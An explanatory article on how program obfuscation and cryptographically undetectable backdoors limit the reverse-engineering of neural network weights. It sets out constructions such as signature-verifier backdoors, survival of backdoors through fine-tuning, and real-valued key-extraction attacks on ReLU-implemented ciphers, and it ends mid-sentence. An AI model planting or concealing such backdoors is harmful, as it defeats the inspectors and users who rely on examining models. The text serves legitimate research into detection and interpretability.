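# Program obfuscation and undetectable backdoors as limits on reverse-engineering neural networks

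## What it would mean to read a program out of a network's weights

Reverse-engineering a neural network means using its weights, the numbers that make up the network, to work out what computation it performs. A network multiplies its input by some of the weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple functions, and repeats this layer after layer to produce an output. Training sets the weights automatically, hundreds of billions of them in the largest language models, by repeatedly adjusting them until the network's outputs on many examples are close to the correct ones. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps one as explicit as pseudocode.

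Cryptographers have long worked on the opposite problem of giving someone a program while keeping its workings secret. Two lines of their work bear on interpretability. The first is program obfuscation, which rewrites code so that it still works but is hard to understand. The second concerns backdoors, which are planted mechanisms that change a model's output on chosen inputs and leave it unchanged on almost all others. In 2022, four computer scientists proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in certain simple networks so that no efficient test of the weights reveals it. Researchers disagree about whether such results limit what anyone can learn from a network trained in the ordinary way, in large part because they disagree about what "reading" a network means.

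### Weights as compiled code

Programmers write source code, a compiler turns it into a binary file of machine instructions, and a processor runs the binary. A reverse engineer who has only the binary tries to recover something like the source. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, June 2022) draws an analogy between neural networks and compiled programs. The weights correspond to the binary, and the network's architecture (the fixed plan of layers and connections) corresponds to the processor that runs it. The activations, the intermediate values a network computes on a given input, correspond to the program's memory. A single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, corresponds to a variable. In this sense, decompiling a network means recovering from its weights a description of its computation that a person can read and check.

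A network's weights specify every arithmetic operation it performs, but a list of those operations doesn't explain what the network is computing. Call notes in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* describe the same problem in software, where it is easy to turn a binary into a list of elementary instructions and hard to understand the list. An instruction such as "multiply activation 4,017 by 0.03 and add the result to neuron 212" tells a reader nothing until she knows what the two quantities represent. Olah's example is the statement y = x + 5, which is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know what x and y are. Compiled programs have usually lost their variable names, and the reverse engineer must also work out where in memory one variable stops and the next begins. The problem is worse in networks because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that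 they respond to several unrelated things, so no single meaning fits.

Running the network on many inputs does not get around this, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, and only a tiny fraction can be tried. Reverse engineers of software cope because code is a short description of behaviour over a huge input space, and Olah hopes that the weights, which are also a finite description, can be used in the same way. He expects the job to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program, though he points out that people have eventually understood binaries as large as operating systems.

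The comparison with decompiling software is weaker in one respect. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah notes that software goes from goals to source code to binary, while a network goes more or less straight from a training objective to weights. A network therefore has no original source code to recover, and a short, readable version may not exist. Cryptography deals with cases where someone deliberately makes a program hard to understand, which is not the aim of either compilation or training.

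### Three aims, and an example that separates them

Someone who inspects a network may have any of three goals. Recovering the algorithm means learning what the network computes. Finding the trigger means producing an input, or a change to an input, that activates a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour someone planted. Detecting the backdoor means learning only whether the network has one. Success at one of these goals does not necessarily bring success at the others.

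Suppose a network approves or refuses loan applications, and someone adds a branch to it before delivery. The branch reads two whole numbers from the input and multiplies them. If both numbers are greater than 1 and their product is 3233, the branch overrides the network and approves the loan. On every other input, the network behaves as it did before. A neural network can implement such a branch because any circuit of logic gates has an equivalent network of simple threshold units with the same depth.

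A reader who has worked out what the branch does has recovered the algorithm, or at least the part that matters here. She has also detected the backdoor, since a loan model has no legitimate reason to check for the number 3233. She can then find the trigger with a pocket calculator by dividing 3233 by each prime in turn until the sixteenth, 53, divides it exactly and gives 61.

The person who adds the branch could instead choose two secret primes of about 1,024 bits each and replace 3233 with their 2,048-bit product. The branch would be as readable as before. It would still multiply, compare and approve, and all of the product's roughly 617 decimal digits would be in the weights. A reader could describe the mechanism completely, including what it does when it fires, and could remove it from the network. But no known classical method would let her write down a loan application that triggers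 it.

Someone can also achieve one of these aims without the others. With 3233 in place, a person who never sees the weights can try all pairs of numbers up to a hundred, find 53 and 61 in fewer than ten thousand attempts, and so have a trigger without having read anything. A person with a clean copy of the file can compare the two versions and learn that someone has altered the network without knowing what the alteration does.

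The largest numbers of this kind that anyone has publicly factored are much smaller than 2,048 bits, which supports the claim that nobody can find the factors. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, a challenge number of about 862 bits. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, this took roughly 4,900 GPU-days with the general number field sieve, an established algorithm whose running time climbs steeply with the size of the number. Sixteen days later Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with the help of the AI model Claude. Numbers of 2,048 bits remain out of reach of classical computers, as Ivezic (2026) stresses in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. A large enough quantum computer could factor them. Late in November 2026 Elon Musk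 passed on a rumour that an AI laboratory had factored a 2,048-bit number, but Business Standard's *Could AI break RSA-2048, an encryption protecting modern banking* found that no laboratory had publicly demonstrated this.

### What cryptographers mean by "hard"

The example relies on the phrase "no known method", which cryptographers replace with a more exact statement about efficient algorithms. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n, and they allow it to make random choices. An algorithm that is efficient in this sense can still be very slow. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* calculates that a factoring algorithm needing n¹⁰ steps, which is polynomial, would take about 1.3 × 10³³ operations on a 2,048-bit number, or some 41 million years on a machine that does a billion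 billion operations a second. Conversely, a theorem that no efficient algorithm succeeds describes what happens as n grows, and by itself it does not guarantee security at any particular size.

A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. The chance of guessing a random n-bit password in one try, 2⁻ⁿ, is negligible, and so is the chance of guessing it in polynomially many tries.

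A one-way function is a function that an efficient algorithm can compute but no efficient algorithm can invert with more than negligible probability when the input is random. Multiplying two large random primes is the textbook candidate, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Almost everything in modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

The words "picked at random" matter because a problem can be hard in the worst case without being hard on average. It is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, and hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on typical instances drawn from a stated distribution. For example, finding a factor of a random whole number is usually easy, since half of all whole numbers are even, and the hard cases are special ones such as products of two large primes. Someone who plants a backdoor needs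 average-case hardness, because he has to generate an instance himself and rely on it being hard.

For some problems, a proof connects average-case difficulty to worst-case difficulty. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions, and finding the shortest steps between its points appears to be hard even for quantum computers. In the learning with errors problem, a solver is given random vectors and the slightly noisy product of each one with a fixed secret vector. The task is to recover the secret, or just to tell the data from pure noise. Oded Regev showed that anyone who could solve this problem on average could also solve lattice problems in the worst case, using a quantum computer to do the conversion, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) explains.

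Regev's argument is a reduction, the method cryptographers use to prove nearly all their security claims. A reduction shows that any efficient attack on a scheme would yield an efficient algorithm for some problem that people believe to be hard. In the loan example the reduction is immediate, because whoever finds a trigger has factored the number. The conclusion always depends on the problem being hard, and confidence in that can rise or fall over time. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that in theory solves some of the lattice problems behind two encryption standards faster than earlier quantum methods. It is faster only at key sizes far beyond those in use, and a review group of 21 researchers estimated that attacking real systems would take a "galactic" number of operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical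 way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Anthropic's statement, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), reports lower long-term confidence in structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity, and higher confidence in unstructured ones. The lattice-based backdoor proof of 2022 assumes hardness for arbitrary lattices, so this result does not obviously weaken it.

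One more notion is needed, a way of saying that two things look alike. Let Pₙ and Qₙ be two probability distributions for each size n. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm A that receives one sample and answers 0 or 1, the difference

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Pₙ] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Qₙ]|

is negligible. Two distributions can satisfy this and still be quite different. An algorithm with unlimited time might separate them easily, and the definition does not care. Statistical indistinguishability is the stricter condition: the distributions lie so close together that no algorithm, however slow, can reliably tell them apart.

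### The formal definition of an undetectable backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the definition of an undetectable backdoor now in general use. Its example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, but the firm might sell customers a small change to their applications, such as in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

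Three efficient algorithms make this precise. Train is the honest procedure. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h, which assigns each input the label +1 or −1. Backdoor is the dishonest one. It draws on the same data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key bk, the secret that lets its holder produce triggers. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′ that must satisfy two conditions:

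- x′ lies within a fixed distance γ of x, and
- h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), so the label flips.

This has to work for every x in a stated set of inputs, which may be all of them. A variant for models with numerical outputs lets the attacker push the output close to either extreme of his choice.

The factoring branch fits with a small adjustment. We reserve 2,048 input coordinates for the two numbers and one more for the label the attacker wants, and have the branch output that label when it fires. The key is the pair of primes. Activate writes them into the reserved coordinates and sets the extra coordinate to the opposite of the current label, so x′ differs from x in at most 2,049 coordinates, a small change if the input has millions.

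A backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, the classifiers that Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train produces. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the examiner can see. With black-box access, she can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, she has the full description of the model, including every weight and connection. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a third, weaker version for an examiner who sees only summary statistics such as the average error. Even black-box undetectability implies that if honest training gives accurate models, the backdoored ones must be accurate too, so triggers must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

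The 2,048-bit branch is black-box undetectable, since nobody will find the two primes by submitting applications. A long random password stored openly in the weights would pass that test equally well. The factoring problem matters only when someone reads the weights, because a stored password would reveal the trigger and the product of the primes does not. The branch is not white-box undetectable, because honest training of a loan classifier does not produce exact multiplication circuits. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a similar case, in which the planted check looks for a valid digital signature, and concludes that someone who looked inside the network might spot the backdoor but could never reverse-engineer its mechanism. That wording blurs two of the aims, because an examiner can read the check but cannot recover the secret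 that makes triggers.

Undetectability is defined "with respect to Train", which means that a backdoored model is always compared with the distribution of models that honest training produces. Suppose an honest firm's training procedure adds a product-checking branch to every model, with a fresh 2,048-bit number each time, and then destroys the primes. A dishonest employee who follows the same procedure but keeps the primes delivers models from exactly the same distribution. No test could tell his models from the others, yet anyone can read the branch in all of them. Conversely, a model can conceal its workings well and still not count as undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss earlier work by Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon in which the malicious model is an obfuscated program, which ordinary training does not produce.

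Undetectability is therefore a property of two ways of producing weights, not of a single file, and its definition assumes an examiner who knows the honest way. If a customer lets the supplier choose the network and training method, the customer has no clean distribution to compare the delivered model with and can do little more than test its behaviour. Prescribing both lets the customer at least check whether the weights look like something the prescribed method would produce. For a large language model, the clean distribution would be whatever the developer's own training run might have produced with other random choices. Outsiders cannot sample from it, and each further sample costs the developer about as much as the first.

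## Digital signatures: a visible check whose trigger cannot be found

Anyone who sees the two primes that trigger the factoring branch can copy them into any loan application, so a supplier who sells approvals would lose control of the trade after the first sale. Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction uses digital signatures to prevent this. It works on any classifier and needs no access to the training data. They build up to it from a simpler version that contains no cryptography.

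### A checksum as a first attempt

The supplier starts with a finished network N that takes d numbers as input. He chooses a number n, say 2,048, that is much smaller than d, splits the d input coordinates into n groups of nearly equal size, and picks n secret bits v₁, …, vₙ at random. He then adds a checksum that computes, for each group, whether the number of non-negative coordinates is odd (1) or even (0). The checksum passes if group i's result equals vᵢ for every i. A selector at the end of the network outputs N's answer if the checksum fails, and the sign of one chosen coordinate if it passes.

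An ordinary input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, because each of the n answers matches its secret bit with probability one half. But the supplier can make any input pass by flipping the sign of one coordinate in each group that doesn't match, and can set the label through the sign of the chosen coordinate. This takes at most n + 1 sign flips and doesn't change any coordinate's magnitude.

The secret bits are in the weights, though, so anyone who reads the network learns how to make triggers. People who never see the weights can also learn the secret from the triggers themselves. If the sign patterns of any three triggered inputs are written as 0s and 1s and added coordinate by coordinate modulo 2, the result has parity vᵢ + vᵢ + vᵢ = vᵢ in each group, so it also passes the check and gives a fourth trigger. Someone with roughly as many triggers as the input has coordinates can recover the whole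 rule with linear algebra.

### What a signature scheme provides

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from a particular person. A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms. The first generates a signing key, which its owner keeps private, and a verification key, which the owner can publish. The second takes the signing key and a message and returns a signature, which is a string of bits. The third takes the verification key, a message and a candidate signature, and accepts or rejects.

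To define security, cryptographers imagine a forger who holds the verification key and can ask the owner to sign any messages she likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies. She wins if she then produces a message-signature pair that the verification algorithm accepts and the owner did not give her. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability. "Strongly" means that she also wins if she produces a new valid signature on a message the owner has already signed. John Rompel, building on work by Moni Naor and Moti Yung, showed that such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

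Valid pairs of message and signature are therefore extremely rare among all strings of bits. Anyone with the verification key can recognise a valid pair, but only the holder of the signing key can make one. With the checksum, anyone who could recognise a passing input could also make one, because both tasks needed the same bits.

### Running the verifier beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues divide the input, here a string of bits, into three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The part w holds most of the input's ordinary content, y is a single bit that stands for the label the attacker wants, and σ is a block of n bits, the length of a signature. The supplier generates a signing key and a verification key vk, and he delivers this model in place of the original h:

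- h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify accepts σ as a signature on (w, y) under vk, and
- h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To get a loan approved, the supplier sets the bit y, signs (w, y) and writes the signature over the last n bits of the application. This changes at most n + 1 bits. The last n bits of an ordinary application are practically never a valid signature, so the original classifier's output is used.

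For every training procedure, the backdoor is black-box undetectable and non-replicable if strongly unforgeable signatures exist, which they do if one-way functions exist. A short reduction proves black-box undetectability. Suppose an efficient method could take the full description of h̃ and find an input on which h̃ and h differ. They differ only where Verify accepts, so that input must contain a valid signature. A forger with only the verification key could then train a classifier, attach the verifier to it (which requires no secret), run the method on the result and read off a forged signature. This would contradict unforgeability, so no such method exists.

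An examiner who can only submit queries is in an even weaker position, because she gets the same answers h would give unless one of her queries happens to contain a valid signature.

### Why one trigger does not lead to the next

In the checksum version, a customer could combine triggers. Here the signature covers w, the rest of the application, so a signature bought for one application does not work on another. Changing a single digit of the signed part also invalidates the signature. Non-replicability is the formal version of this property.

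The definition of a non-replicable backdoor compares two attackers who each try to produce a pair of nearby inputs with different labels. Both have the backdoored model, but the first can also ask the supplier for triggers for as many inputs as she likes. She may not hand back a trigger she was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if she does no better than the second attacker, up to a negligible difference. Simply requiring that nobody without the key can find such a pair would fail, because most classifiers have adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that flip its label even when nobody has planted a backdoor.

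The proof shows how the second attacker can do whatever the first one can. She generates her own pair of keys, replaces the verification key in the model with hers, and runs the first attacker's algorithm on the altered model. When the algorithm queries for triggers, she can supply them because she holds the matching signing key. The new pair of inputs it outputs cannot contain a fresh valid signature, since that would be a forgery. The pair must therefore use a weakness that the original classifier already had, so it also works on the real model.

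A thousand fraudulent applications in the bank's archive would not help it make another. But if the bank had the weights and had found the verifier, it could run the verifier on all its past applications and see exactly which ones carried a signature.

### What a reader of the weights learns

Goldwasser and colleagues say they make "no effort to hide" the signature scheme from someone with white-box access. An examiner who works through the weights can find the verifier, the verification key and the selector that switches the output. She has then recovered the algorithm and detected the backdoor, as with the factoring branch. She can test her description by forcing the verifier's output to "accept" and checking that the override takes effect.

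She still has no trigger. The reduction assumes an attacker who holds the entire model, so reading further will not help her unless she breaks the signature scheme. A common way to check an explanation of a network is to use it to predict an input that produces a certain behaviour, then run the network on that input. This method cannot be used to find the trigger for a signature check, because even a correct and complete explanation does not lead to such an input.

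All of this assumes that she notices the verifier among the other weights, which depends partly on its size and shape. Verification can be a long computation, which would require a deep network. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by lengthening the signature to include a record of every intermediate step of the original verification. The network then only has to check that each recorded step follows from a few others, which it can do for all steps at once, and confirm that every check succeeded. This part has constant depth c, so adding it to a classifier of depth d produces one of depth max(c, d).

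With a lattice-based signature scheme, they bring the constant down to four. The public key consists of matrices A₁, …, Aₙ and whole numbers y₁, …, yₙ. A signature on a message m, written as a row of bits, is a column of bits σ that satisfies

m · Aᵢ · σ = yᵢ (mod q) for every i.

Finding a solution made of 0s and 1s is hard, and the signing key is a piece of extra information about the matrices that makes it easy. Four layers suffice to check a solution:

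1. The first layer multiplies every message bit by every signature bit.
2. The second adds up these products with weights taken from the matrices, subtracts yᵢ, and applies the function sin(πz/q), which is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q.
3. The third tests whether each result is close enough to zero.
4. The fourth outputs 1 if all of them are.

A classifier of depth d thus becomes one of depth max(d, 4). Goldwasser and colleagues hope that such a network looks more like a naturally trained one, but they say that they cannot make this precise or prove it. There is reason to doubt it, because the second layer has sine units, which few trained classifiers use, and whole-number weights, which training almost never produces. An examiner familiar with honestly trained networks could notice both.

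### Fine-tuning leaves the check in place

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive when a customer trains the delivered model a little further on her own data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. The customer has no valid signatures, so the verifier's final unit stays off on every example she uses. If that unit is a threshold unit or a ReLU, which outputs max(x, 0), small changes to the weights behind it don't affect the output. Those weights therefore have zero gradient, and training leaves them unchanged.

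They also prove, more generally, that any network of threshold units can be rewritten as an equivalent one, about three times as large and one layer deeper, that gradient descent does not change at all, whatever loss function the customer chooses. The new network contains three copies of the old one and a final unit that takes a majority vote. A small change to any one weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit's own weights don't matter either, because it compares the sum of the three votes with 3/2, and since the copies always agree, the sum is always 0 or 3.

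This result is weaker than it may appear. A threshold unit's output jumps between 0 and 1, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere even without the copies, which is why people do not train networks of such units by gradient descent. A customer whose fine-tuning had no effect would also become suspicious. It is more worrying if only the verifier persists, because the rest of the model then trains normally. However, the argument covers only losses computed from the model's outputs. Many training recipes also penalise large weights, and the gradient of that penalty would shrink the verifier's weights at every step.

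### Signature backdoors on image classifiers

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built the construction for image classification. They hide a message and its signature in the least significant bits of chosen pixels, a change too small to see. A decoder extracts both and passes them to a verifier. If the signature is valid, the verifier swaps the scores of two classes so that a wrong class scores highest. The message includes the image's true label, which identifies the class that must not score highest.

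On a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, triggers reduced accuracy from 92.26% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet. When Ngo and colleagues wrote the signature at the wrong pixel positions, accuracy was the same as without a backdoor. They used two signature schemes. Ed25519 signatures take 512 bits, which fit easily into the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Dilithium2, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, needs about 19,000 bits and fits only into the larger ImageNet images. Extracting a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image, a delay that a customer could measure without seeing the weights.

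These experiments are weak evidence about neural networks themselves, because the verifier is a separate block beside the classifier, not part of its trained weights. Anyone who received the whole package could see the verifier immediately, and Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their applications need strict black-box access. They also assume that the attacker can submit raw image files, and compressing or resizing an image would probably destroy the hidden bits.

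Three of the paper's applications use the same mechanism to benefit the model's owner. In the first, a valid signature makes the model give prearranged answers, which proves who owns it. The model matched all of these answers with valid signatures, but 14% on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet without them. The second returns useless answers to anyone who lacks a key, and the third traces a leaked copy to the customer who received it. Finding a signature check in a model's weights therefore shows that someone put it there, but an analyst still has to examine what the check controls to tell whether it is a backdoor or a watermark.

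### Inputs that are not bits

Signature schemes work on bits, while the inputs of a neural network are real numbers. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues takes inputs made of 0s and 1s, and they remark that the sign of a real number can stand for a bit. That works if the first layer has threshold units, which output exactly 0 or 1 for any input. Most modern networks use ReLUs or similar units instead, and a network of ReLUs computes a continuous function, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1. An attacker can feed it a "bit" of 0.3 or −7 and see what comes out. In his talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA cryptosystem, says "they missed all the fun" in their 2022 treatment of this point, though he calls it technically correct.

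His basic example is a single ReLU that responds to only one string of bits. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 on the input 101 and 0 on the other seven three-bit strings. For n bits, someone who can only try strings of bits needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts to find the right one, but someone who can submit real numbers needs only n. She raises one coordinate at a time by n, keeping all the others at 0.5, and the output is positive if that bit of the secret string is 1 and zero if it is 0. A long password stored in a network as one such unit would therefore be safe from someone who can only enter bits, but someone who can enter arbitrary real numbers could recover it quickly, even with only black-box access.

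Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), including Shamir, show in *Deep Neural Cryptography* that the problem affects real ciphers. They wrote AES, the standard cipher that encrypts 128-bit blocks, as a ReLU network in the natural way. The network gives the right answer on every string of bits, but an attacker who submits real numbers instead of bits can extract the secret key. The attack had a 100% success rate in their experiments. (Schneier on Security's *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* (2025) reported the paper under an earlier title, "How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks".)

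AES begins by combining each input bit x with a key bit k using exclusive-or, which the network computes as ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x). The attacker sets x to a tiny positive number ε and then to −ε. If k is 0, the result is ε both times and the final output does not change. If k is 1, the result is 1 − ε the first time and 1 + ε the second, and the difference usually carries through to the output. The attacker can recover each key bit this way. Clamping inputs to the range from 0 to 1 stops this attack, but Shamir describes another that works despite the clamping. AES next sends groups of eight bits through a fixed table, in which exactly one entry consists of eight zeros. When a group maps to that entry, small changes to the input do not change the network's output. The attacker tries different inputs until she finds one where this happens, and from it she can work out eight key bits at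 a time.

As a remedy, the network first pushes every input below about one third to 0 and every input above about two thirds to 1, then forces all outputs to zero if any input lies in between. Outside that middle band, the network's output depends only on the cipher's output for a string of bits and on quantities the attacker can compute herself, so she learns nothing from real-valued queries that she could not learn from binary ones. The remedy adds a constant number of layers and a number of units proportional to the size of the input and output. In the timing runs published with the code for *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), it slowed encryption by 0.3% to 2.8%.

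A signature verifier has no secret key to leak, but it might accept a "signature" made of real numbers that corresponds to no valid string of bits. For example, the last step of verification is to confirm that all n checks returned 1. A single ReLU that subtracts n − 1 from their sum does this correctly on bits, but it also outputs 1 if one check returns n and all the others return 0. An attacker with the weights who could push one intermediate value high enough would have a trigger, even if the signature scheme were secure. According to Shamir, the same protection removes this risk. Anyone who finds a real-valued input that the protected verifier accepts can convert it into a valid signature made of bits, and has therefore forged one. The reduction of 2022 then applies again.

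The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, recovered the key of the protected AES network in 128 queries. Their attack uses an input value that the protection should round to a bit but doesn't, because of rounding errors in the arithmetic. They found such values in all four common number formats, from 16 to 64 bits, so higher precision doesn't help. An extra clamp before the rounding step blocks the attack, but Kim and Lee leave open whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision. A verifier has no cipher key to recover, but the protection for signatures depends on the same rounding step, so its proof has the same gap. An examiner who has found a verifier in a network should therefore look for flaws in the supplier's implementation before concluding that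 she can't find the trigger.

### A puzzle network that computes a hash

The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network with all its weights and asked people to work out what it does. The network contains a one-way function, so the puzzle was a small test of how much people can learn from the weights of such a network. As Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* explains, the network outputs 0 for almost all inputs, and its makers were not sure that anyone could solve the puzzle. The puzzle page advised solvers to start with the last two layers.

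Solvers reported that the network computes MD5, a hash function that turns a text of any length into 128 bits, in a heavily disguised and slightly faulty form, and compares the result with a stored value. It is easy to find two texts with the same MD5 hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a given hash. One solver tried for about five days and failed. He had identified the function by describing the network's behaviour to ChatGPT, which suggested MD5, and then confirmed it by hashing known words and checking that the network's internal values matched.

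He then found the answer by guessing. Reading the weights had shown him that the network computed MD5, which ordinary software computes about a thousand times faster, so he could test candidates that much faster until one matched the stored hash. The search succeeded because the designers had picked an input that someone could guess. Had they picked a long random string, he would have understood the network just as completely but would not have found the trigger.

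## Program obfuscation: what code can and cannot be made to hide

The designers of the Jane Street puzzle disguised a hash function by hand, and solvers recognised it anyway. Cryptographers want a disguise with a proof that it works. An obfuscator is an algorithm that rewrites whole programs to hide how they work. It would protect a backdoor's mechanism as well as its triggers, whereas a signature check protects only the triggers. How much an obfuscator can protect depends on the definition of hiding. No obfuscator can satisfy the most natural definition for all programs. A weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation, looks achievable and is stronger than it first appears.

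### The ideal of a sealed box

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the journal version of a paper from 2001, began the theoretical study of the subject. Their ideal is black-box obfuscation, in which the scrambled code reveals nothing beyond the program's inputs and outputs. They treat programs as circuits of logic gates. An obfuscator O turns a circuit C into a new circuit O(C) that must meet three conditions:

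- O(C) computes the same function as C.
- O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C.
- Whatever someone can efficiently compute from O(C), she could also have computed efficiently by submitting queries to C.

To make the last condition exact, take any efficient algorithm A that reads O(C) and outputs a single bit. There must be an efficient algorithm S, called a simulator, that can only query C and yet outputs 1 with almost the same probability:

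|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S with queries to C = 1]| is negligible.

The definition restricts A to one bit of output. If A could output longer strings, it could output O(C) itself, which is a working program, and for many functions no amount of querying is enough to write one. Barak and colleagues wanted to prove an impossibility, so they chose the weakest requirement they could, because an obfuscator that fails it also fails every stronger version.

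Some programs meet the ideal easily. If an efficient algorithm can learn a function exactly from queries, the obfuscator can publish the program that algorithm produces, since that program depends only on the function's inputs and outputs. A less trivial case is a password check, or point function, which outputs 1 on one secret input and 0 on all others. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) reviews several ways to hide a point function. In the simplest, the program stores a hash of the secret and compares it with the hash of the input, as the Jane Street network does. The proof that this is secure treats the hash as a perfectly random function.

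### Feeding one program to another

No obfuscator can do this for every program. The proof starts with a pair of programs that no obfuscator can hide when they are given together. Both are built from two random strings, a and b, each k bits long.

- Vault outputs b on the input a, and k zeros on every other input.
- Tester takes the code of a program P as its input. It runs P on a and outputs 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

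Someone who holds obfuscated versions of Vault and Tester can give Vault's obfuscated code to Tester as input, and Tester will output 1. Obfuscation doesn't change the result, because Tester only runs the code it receives, and the obfuscated Vault must still map a to b. If they instead use Blank, a program that always outputs k zeros, the same procedure gives 0 unless b is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ.

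Someone who can only submit queries would have to guess a to tell Vault from Blank, because the two agree on every other input. Tester doesn't help her, because it returns 0 for any program she writes unless that program maps a to b, and she knows neither string. With k = 128, each attempt succeeds with probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Someone with the code can tell Vault from Blank almost every time, so no simulator limited to queries can reproduce the code-holder's bit, which contradicts the definition.

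To complete the argument, Tester must stop running P after a fixed number of steps, since P might never halt. To get a single program that nobody can hide, Barak and colleagues combine Vault and Tester, adding an input bit that selects Vault when it is 0 and Tester when it is 1. Anyone who holds the combined program can make two copies, fix the bit to 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and feed the first copy to the second.

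That last step fails for circuits, which, like most neural networks, accept inputs of a fixed length. The obfuscated circuit is longer than its own input, so one copy does not fit into the other. Barak and colleagues therefore give Tester a secret encryption key and three new functions. On request it

- hands out encryptions of the bits of a,
- takes two encrypted bits and a logical operation, and returns the result in encrypted form, and
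- takes k encrypted bits and returns a if they decrypt to b.

The code-holder works through Vault gate by gate, using Tester to carry out each gate on encrypted bits. She ends with an encryption of b, submits it to Tester, and receives a. Someone who can only query Vault cannot do this, because she cannot see its gates and Vault accepts only unencrypted inputs.

This version of the attack needs encryption, which requires one-way functions. But an efficient black-box obfuscator would yield a one-way function, because obfuscating a program that releases one bit on a secret input hides that bit. So if such an obfuscator existed, one-way functions would exist too, and the attack would work against it. This proves, without any unproven assumption, that efficient black-box obfuscation of all circuits is impossible.

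Barak and colleagues go further by adding a part that, on the input a, outputs the full description of Tester and one more random string. Anyone who has any program for the combined function can then reconstruct the original source code exactly, while someone who can only query the function cannot distinguish the extra string from an unrelated random one. The obfuscator still fails if it has unlimited running time or is allowed a small probability of error on each input.

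### How far the impossibility reaches

Barak and colleagues rightly call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", because its programs were built to reveal their secrets. The theorem rules out a method that hides every program perfectly, but it does not imply that most programs can be read. The attack also requires knowing how the designers put Vault and Tester together, and it does not help with the factoring branch, whose primes are absent from the code.

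The impossibility result does not threaten the signature backdoor either. Barak and colleagues construct signature schemes that are secure by the usual definition, yet anyone can extract the signing key from any program that signs. A backdoored model contains only the verification key, so it has no signing key to extract.

If factoring is hard, some of the programs that cannot be obfuscated are constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, which are the same thing as shallow networks of threshold units. Even an obfuscator designed only for such networks would therefore fail on some of them. Goldwasser and Kalai's *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* shows that a large class of more natural programs also cannot be obfuscated when the attacker has some additional information related to the program. This setting is more realistic, because an examiner usually knows something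 besides the code.

The theorem is therefore little help to someone trying to reverse-engineer a particular network, because it guarantees only that perfect concealment fails in some cases, not that it fails for that network.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker definition that their proof does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) must still preserve the function and keep the size polynomial. The definition replaces the sealed box with the requirement that iO(C₁) and iO(C₂) be computationally indistinguishable for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size that compute the same function.

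Suppose a bank approves an applicant who has an income (x) and who also has either collateral (y) or a guarantor (z). One circuit computes "x and (y or z)", and another computes "(x and y) or (x and z)". They pass different values along their internal wires but always agree on the answer:

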